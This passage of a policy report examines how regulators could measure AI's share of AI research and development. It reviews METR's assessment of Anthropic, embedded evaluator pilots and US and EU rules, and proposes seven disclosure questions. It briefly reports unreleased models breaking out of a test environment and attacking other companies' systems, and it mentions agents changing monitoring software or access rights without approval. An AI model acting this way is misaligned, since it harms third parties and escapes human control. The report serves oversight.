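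METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The benchmarks mostly cover well-specified tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether models are improving as fast at choosing which problems to work on.

The assessment offers some check on the Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. Their estimate is close to the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks may be needed to double progress. Cotra calculates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because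 further improvements become harder to find.

Under Greenblatt's formula, however, a true twelvefold gain in labour would make progress almost 3 times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. Whether the polls look accurate or inflated depends on which model of research is used, and the published evidence isn't enough to show which model is right.

### What readers can verify

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Readers can therefore check some of METR's conclusions much better than others.

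| Conclusion | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Released models have improved quickly | They can test these models on public benchmarks |
| Unreleased models continue the faster trend | They can see scores that METR published but can't test the models |
| Growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration | Very little, because the conclusion relies on internal records |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons |
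| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased internal models make that reading much less plausible. They provide the strongest evidence of a lasting acceleration, but the public can't test them.

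Redaction sometimes requires less trust than this. In its earlier pilot with four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. But research methods may be more sensitive than the risks of rogue AI agents that the pilot examined.

METR disclosed other facts that help readers judge its work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These facts don't show that METR's estimate is wrong, but a regulator relying on evaluators should ensure that evaluators' access doesn't depend on staying on good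 terms with the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While METR was finishing this work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", a more lasting arrangement.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company argues that some of the evidence, such as computing and training information, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator would need that same information to explain why research had sped up.

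OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms differ by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, from early December, to a few models and selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions.

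Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, METR could not have published its 1.9× estimate for Anthropic, which includes such models. Two other terms soften the restriction. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The committee can then act on evidence that the public can't see, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it should have acted.

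Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its work, and soon used it. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

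Critics had already objected that the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had offered "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also says the agreements don't meet that pledge, but welcomes them because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

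In these pilots, Apollo and Transluce are examining how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. Neither has described a plan to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. A developer could therefore give several evaluators deep access without anyone checking its figures for uplift or AI-written code. Even with deep access, results from two companies won't be comparable if the evaluators use different methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

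### Spot checks against logs

An evaluator inside a company can test many of the company's counts by checking a random sample of records. Suppose a developer reports that people approved all 1,000 of its small training runs in a quarter. The evaluator picks 60 runs at random and looks for the approvals. If 5% of the runs lacked approval, the chance of finding at least one of them in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If all 60 have approvals, the evaluator can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the 1,000 runs lack approval.

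The same sample is poor at finding rare events. If only two of the 1,000 runs lacked approval, it would include at least one of them only 12% of the time. A missed run could be the most dangerous of the quarter, so the evaluator should check every large run and sample only the small ones.

Picking runs from the company's own list can't reveal runs missing from it. Financial auditors therefore also start from an independent record and check that its entries appear in the report. The evaluator could similarly pick some large jobs from the bill for computing power or the cluster's job history and check whether the company included them in its answer. This works only if the history is complete and the people or AI agents who started the jobs couldn't alter it.

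Logs are better at disproving some claims than at proving them. If an engineer approved a 2,000-line change four seconds after opening it, the engineer almost certainly didn't read it. But if the file was open for an hour, the engineer may have read it carefully or been away from the desk. Similarly, a log can confirm that an AI agent proposed an experiment, but the researcher may have suggested the idea earlier in a conversation that wasn't logged.

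Spot checks can test the facts behind an estimate of uplift, but they can't confirm the estimate. If staff say that AI lets them run five times as many experiments as a year ago, an evaluator can count the experiments in both periods. If the number has only doubled, the company should explain the difference before it publishes the estimate. If it has risen fivefold, the evaluator still has to find out how much of the increase came from AI, how much came from new staff and computing power, and whether the company learned anything from the extra experiments.

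## Rewriting the questions that laws and bills ask

No AI law in force in the United States requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does. Existing laws require statements about catastrophic risk instead, so a company could let AI run 90% of its experiments and truthfully report that it sees little danger in doing so. One bill in Congress would require developers to disclose the extent of their AI use, but only if they want the government to test a model and an official asks for the information.

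### Rules about risk and rules about use

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) and the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (H.R. 10180, 2026), are also relevant.

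| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Subject | Extent of AI use in R&D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk from "internal use" | No |
| RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk from "internal use" | No, though an agency may add requirements |
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Systemic risk | No |
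| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Systemic risk, with a description of each model's uses | In words, not numbers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee at the last record in September | Catastrophic risk from "internal use" | No |
| H.R. 10180 | Bill, introduced in August, no votes at the last record in September | AI's research ability and "the extent to which" developers used AI | Yes, on request |

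Neither bill was moving quickly in September. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the floor.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state's emergency agency a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Faster research doesn't meet this definition by itself, even if it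 gives a company a dangerous model sooner.

The word "any" is a further weakness, because a developer that made no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The FRONTIER Act would require "a summary of an assessment", which implies that an assessment exists. New York kept California's "any" but gave its agency more control over timing. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York the agency has to agree to the change.

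An August 2026 report on automated AI R&D by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the two state laws "do not require any disclosures specific to automated R&D". It also concluded that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in July, when unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. One reason is that SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition.

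The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to report how much AI contributed to their research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including a description of how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models. A company could write that its engineers use the model for coding and testing, which would be true whether AI wrote 10% of the code or 90%.

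Another American bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, as quoted by the Institute for Progress. A company would therefore have to report a model that could automate research even if nobody used it that way, but might not have to report a weaker model that its staff relied on for nearly everything.

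### When internal use begins

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". At one laboratory, all 2,000 employees might have access to a new model but open it about once a week. At another, 12 researchers might run it on thousands of chips day and night. The first laboratory could say its use isn't extensive because each employee rarely opens the model, and the second could say the same because so few people use it.

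The FRONTIER Act omits "extensively" but creates a different problem. It requires a public report on a model only when the company "deploys" it, which the bill defines as making it available to third parties. The company's framework must also cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model", but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

Suppose a model finishes training in March. Twelve researchers start using it in April, the rest of the staff in June, and customers in September. The public report is also due in September, when the model may already have helped build its successor. The decision to use the model internally could fall in April or June, or even before March if researchers had already tried unfinished versions.

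A company that never sells its models would escape most of these duties. California and New York require internal-use summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, but covers only developers that also spend at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would owe no summary under any of the three. It might also be the most automated laboratory, because with no customers to serve, it could use all its computing power for research. Spending or computing power would be a better test than revenue.

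The computing threshold creates a less serious gap. All three texts cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer could do much of its automated research with a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. If that model fell below the threshold, the developer might leave it out of its disclosure. A question about the extent of AI use should cover every AI system that does the work, whatever its size.

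### "Unsupervised" and "without human review"

H.R. 10180 comes closest to asking the right question. It would bar the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology from agreeing to test a developer's model before release unless the developer agreed to answer questions about AI's part in building it. The director could then request information such as:

- "a metric maintained by such developer in the ordinary course of business"
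- an estimate of the extent to which the developer used AI "without human review"
- a description of how the developer made the estimate.

PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, an online summary of the bill, describes the second of these as "estimates of unsupervised usage". The word "unsupervised" doesn't appear in the bill, and it means something different from "without human review". Work that an agent does alone over a weekend is unsupervised, but it is still reviewed if an engineer reads every line on Monday. An engineer can also supervise an agent all day without reviewing what it produces. H.R. 10180 doesn't define human review, so an engineer who glances at a summary of the work might count as a reviewer.

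"Extent" also needs a unit. Suppose AI made 10,000 code changes, 4,000 of them unreviewed, and ran 500 experiments, 50 of them unreviewed. Those 50 experiments used 60% of the computing power for experiments. The company could defensibly report the extent of unreviewed use as 40% of code changes, 10% of experiments, or 60% of the computing power for experiments.

The bill also covers AI that developers used to "facilitate or conduct" research on a particular model. An AI that summarises papers facilitates research, so nearly every project would count. Much of a developer's work, such as improving its training software, benefits several models, so two companies could divide similar work among their models differently.

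Asking for a metric the developer already keeps is sensible, because the developer doesn't have to create a new one and evaluators can start from a number that somebody in the company understands. But companies keep different metrics, and a company that keeps none has nothing to report. The director could ask for more, because the bill presents the three kinds of information as examples.

According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill's aim is to understand "who is actually training and improving these models". The bill could do this only for companies that want a federal test, since it would require nothing of the others. It might even discourage some companies from having their models tested.

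### Which false statements the rules cover

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. New York's law uses the same words. A developer that exaggerated how much of its code is written by AI would probably not violate either law, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed that a person reads every change an AI makes might violate both, since human review is one way to manage the risk.

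The FRONTIER Act has a narrower ban on knowingly false statements, which covers the public reports on released models but not the confidential summaries of internal use. Lying in a summary could still be a crime, because a general federal law prohibits knowingly lying to an agency about something material. But it wouldn't carry the bill's own penalty of up to $1 million a day, as a false statement in a public report would. Adding one sentence to the bill would extend the ban to every answer on a required form.

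### Seven illustrative items

The following untested examples show how a regulator could ask directly about AI use. Each covers the developer, its affiliates and its contractors from 1 July to 30 September 2026, unless it gives other dates. A respondent may enter "not recorded" in place of any number.

> 1. How many lines of code did the company merge into its shared repositories, and how many of those did an AI system write? Count code that AI translated from another programming language as written by AI, but not suggestions that completed less than a line. Exclude tests and configuration files from both numbers.
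>
> 2. How many times did an AI agent take each of these actions before a person had approved that particular action: (a) merge code; (b) start a computing job that cost more than $10,000; (c) change anyone's access rights; (d) change software that monitors AI agents? How many of each had a person examined by 14 October? Approving a budget or a general policy does not count as approving an action.
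>
> 3. How many training runs used more than $1 million of computing power? Divide them into runs that no person approved, runs that a person approved on an AI system's recommendation, other runs that a person approved, and runs with no record. What was the total cost of smaller runs?
>
> 4. How many models did the company first make available to third parties or to more than 100 of its own staff? For how many did an AI system recommend the release? For how many did a named person make the final decision after reading a sample of the model's raw test answers? Count an updated model again if it has a new version number.
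>
> 5. How much computing power did the company use, and how much of that ran AI systems that were doing research and development for the company? Include writing code, designing experiments and analysing results. Exclude answers that a model generates during its own training.
>
> 6. (For managers of research and engineering teams.) Suppose your team had worked without AI in September, after three months to adjust to its absence, while other teams kept theirs. How many months would your team have needed to produce work as valuable to the company as its actual work in September?
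>
> 7. How many times faster did the company's models improve from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 than in the two years before? Include internal models and name the benchmarks. Give a central estimate, a range with an 80% chance of containing the true figure, and the chance that the figure exceeds 2. Then give the same for the next 12 months.

| Item | Answer format | Basis | Public or confidential |
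|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code | Two counts | Version-control records | Percentage public, counts confidential |
| 2. Unapproved actions | Two counts for each kind of action | Agent logs | Confidential |
| 3. Training decisions | Five counts and a cost | Approval records and computing bills | Counts public, cost confidential |
| 4. Release decisions | Three counts | Release records | Public |
| 5. Computing power | Two totals, in hours of a standard AI chip | Computing accounts | Confidential |
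| 6. Value uplift | Numbers invited and answering, median, and range of the middle half | Managers' judgement | Summary public, individual answers confidential |
| 7. Progress acceleration | Two estimates, each with a range and a probability | Calculation from benchmark scores for the past, judgement for the forecast | Estimates public, calculations confidential |

Item 2 separates the two ideas that readers of H.R. 10180 might confuse by counting what agents did without permission and how much of that a person later examined. The two extra weeks give people time to read work that agents finished on the last day of September. The answers should stay confidential because they would show an attacker which actions an agent can take unchecked.

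Item 4 replaces "extensively" with a threshold of 100 staff. The number is arbitrary, but every company can apply it the same way. Item 5 covers the 12 researchers who use thousands of chips, whom item 4 would miss.

Item 6 adapts METR's question about months of equally valuable work so that managers answer it about their teams. The three months of adjustment matter because a team that had just lost its AI would do worse than one that had learned to work without it.

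### One laboratory's answers

Someone at Kestrel, a fictional laboratory, fills in the form honestly. The third column shows an answer that another honest person there could have given from the same facts.

| Item | Kestrel's answer | Another honest answer | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI wrote 3.4 of 4.0 million lines (85%) | 3.8 of 4.4 million (86%) | An agent changed the layout of 400,000 old lines, and Kestrel didn't count this as writing |
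| 2 | (a) 12,000, (b) 45, (c) 6, (d) 0; people later examined 2,000, 45, 6 and 0 | (a) 30,000, with the rest unchanged | Engineers approved 18,000 other changes in batches, after reading only a list of titles |
| 3 | 22 runs: none unapproved, 17 approved on AI's recommendation, 4 others approved, 1 with no record; smaller runs cost $30 million | 0, 20, 1 and 1; same cost | For three runs, AI had recommended the settings but not the run itself |
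| 4 | 2 models; AI recommended releasing 1; a person decided on both after reading samples | 14 models | Kestrel updated its internal model 12 times without changing the main version number, but each update had a build number |
| 5 | 60 of 500 million chip-hours (12%) | 100 of 500 million (20%) | An older model spent 40 million chip-hours writing training data for a new one |
| 6 | 34 of 40 managers answered; median 1.8 months, middle half 1.4–2.5 | Median 2.2 months | Some managers ignored what their teams had learned from failed experiments |
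| 7 | Past year 1.7, range 1.2–2.6, 30% chance of exceeding 2; next year 2.2, range 1.4–3.5, 60% chance | Past year 2.1, with a similar range | A different set of benchmarks gave more weight to coding |

The regulator can ignore the disagreement about layout, because it changes the share by only one percentage point. Batch approvals matter much more. If AI made 50,000 changes in the quarter, the share without prior approval is 24% under Kestrel's answer and 60% under the other. The regulator should therefore first rule on whether someone who reads only titles has approved a change. Training data should come next, because it would raise Kestrel's research share of computing power by two thirds.

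The regulator can't settle items 6 and 7 as completely. It could tell managers to count lessons from failed experiments, but they would still disagree about what those lessons were worth. It could choose the benchmarks for item 7, but models would eventually reach the maximum scores. The two central estimates fall on opposite sides of 2, but readers can see from Kestrel's range that this could easily happen.

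Even with these disagreements, a regulator would learn from the form that people had examined only 2,000 of the 12,000 code changes that agents merged without approval. Kestrel could have left this out of a risk summary and still truthfully said that it considered the risk from internal use low.

### The cost of answering

Most of the work for items 1 to 5 is setting up the records. A company that already tags AI-written code and logs its agents' actions could extract the counts in a few days each quarter. The survey for item 6 would take about 13 hours in total if 40 managers spent 20 minutes each.

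Item 7 could take much more work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Repeating that every quarter would occupy two people all year. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI could easily afford this, but few people know the models and the statistics well enough to do it. It would be reasonable to require the full calculation once a year, with a short update each quarter that explains any material change.

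A developer might have to describe the same activities to California, New York, the federal government and the European Union, in different words and on different schedules. California and New York may accept a federal report of a safety incident in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict, but neither state's law has a similar provision for internal-use summaries. If all four governments accepted the same form, developers would have less work, and the governments could compare what companies had told each of them.

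The Institute for Progress wants developers to publish many similar figures, including how often people review AI's work and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. But it doesn't recommend requiring this information by law. It would reserve legal mandates mainly for risk management, and it warns against creating regulatory machinery that others could misuse. That caution makes sense for its full list, which covers training data and the sources of progress in detail. A requirement to answer seven questions, several of them confidentially, would need much less of it. Without a requirement, each company can choose its own definitions and stop publishing a figure when it becomes awkward.

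### Gaming the figures

A figure may stop being accurate once it has consequences. If regulators used item 3 to decide which companies needed closer oversight, a developer could split a $1.2 million training run into two $600,000 runs so that it wouldn't count as large. The item therefore also covers the total cost of smaller runs. If the number of large runs fell from 22 to 5 while spending on smaller runs rose from $30 million to $70 million, a regulator would have good reason to ask the developer why.

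Item 2 gives companies a reason to have staff approve actions without reading them. To discourage this, the regulator could ask for the median time people spent on each approval. A company could manipulate that figure too, but doing so would take more effort and involve more people who might object.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If companies thought that a high count on the form could lead directly to such an order, they would try to report a low one. The government would do better to treat a worrying answer as a reason to investigate. The bill already lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an extra outside assessment of the largest developers. An honest answer would then lead to an assessment, which a company would accept much more readily than a suspension.

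A dangerous practice could continue during an inspection, so the emergency power should remain available. But the Secretary should need more evidence than the company's own figure before using it.

### Items that stop working

The form will become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. Kestrel's answer to item 1 is already close to the maximum. Once every company reports that AI writes about 99% of its code, the item will no longer distinguish between companies, and the regulator can replace it with one about research decisions.

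Item 6 will fail less obviously. If a team could produce only 5% as much value without AI, its manager should answer 20 months. If the team could produce nothing without AI, no number of months would be enough. A manager with three people and 500 agents may already be close to that point, and an average that included such a team would be a poor measure of the other teams. The regulator could add the answer option "could not do this work without AI" and publish the share of managers who choose it.

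Item 2 may become unmanageable. When agents take millions of actions a day, nobody can approve each one, and a high count of unapproved actions may be normal at every company. The list of actions should then be shorter and focus on those that could weaken human control, such as changes to access rights or monitoring software. A count of zero unapproved actions of this kind would be informative even at a company that had automated everything else.

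### Statute or agency form

Putting the items in a statute would prevent a company from quietly persuading officials to drop a question. It would also prevent a new administration from withdrawing the form on its own, as the White House did with the software security attestation less than two years after its release. Legislators would also have to defend the questions in public.

But statutes take a long time to write and change. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor complained at the time that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments followed in March, and developers will have no obligations under the act until January 2027. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy in less than half that time.

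SB 53 partly addresses this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies the law covers. The department does not have to review "internal use" or "extensively", which affect what those companies report. The legislature would have to adopt any change.

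New York's RAISE Act leaves more room to add questions about AI use. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, on a form that the office designs. The statement mainly covers ownership and contacts, and developers normally renew it every two years, which is too infrequent for such questions. But the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would improve safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to add the seven items to the quarterly summaries. A developer might argue that the power to consider requirements doesn't include the power to impose them, so it would help if the legislature clarified the wording.

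The FRONTIER Act is less flexible on this point. The Under Secretary could prescribe the format of reports and would have 180 days to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. A common format would make the internal-use summaries easier to compare. But a company could object that asking how much it uses AI goes beyond format, because the bill requires only a summary of risks.

An agency can be slow too. The FRONTIER Act would require public notice and comment for its regulations, and a federal agency that asks ten or more companies the same questions generally needs approval from the White House budget office, which takes months. The agency would also need staff who understand the work. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models. New York has a simpler source of money: it will charge large developers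 for the cost of running its law.

The best division is for the statute to settle who must answer, how often and on which subjects, while the agency writes and revises the questions. A legislature could use wording like this:

> Each quarter, a developer shall report, on a form issued by the agency, how much of its research and development AI systems carried out. The form shall cover AI's share of the work, actions that no person reviewed, AI's part in decisions to train and release models, computing power, the value of AI to research teams, and the pace of progress. The agency shall test each question with people who do this work before requiring answers to it. When the agency changes a question, it shall ask the old and new versions together for at least two quarters.

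Under this wording, the agency would have to keep human review on the form even if companies disliked the question, but it could change what counts as review if engineers found a new way to approve 18,000 changes without reading them.
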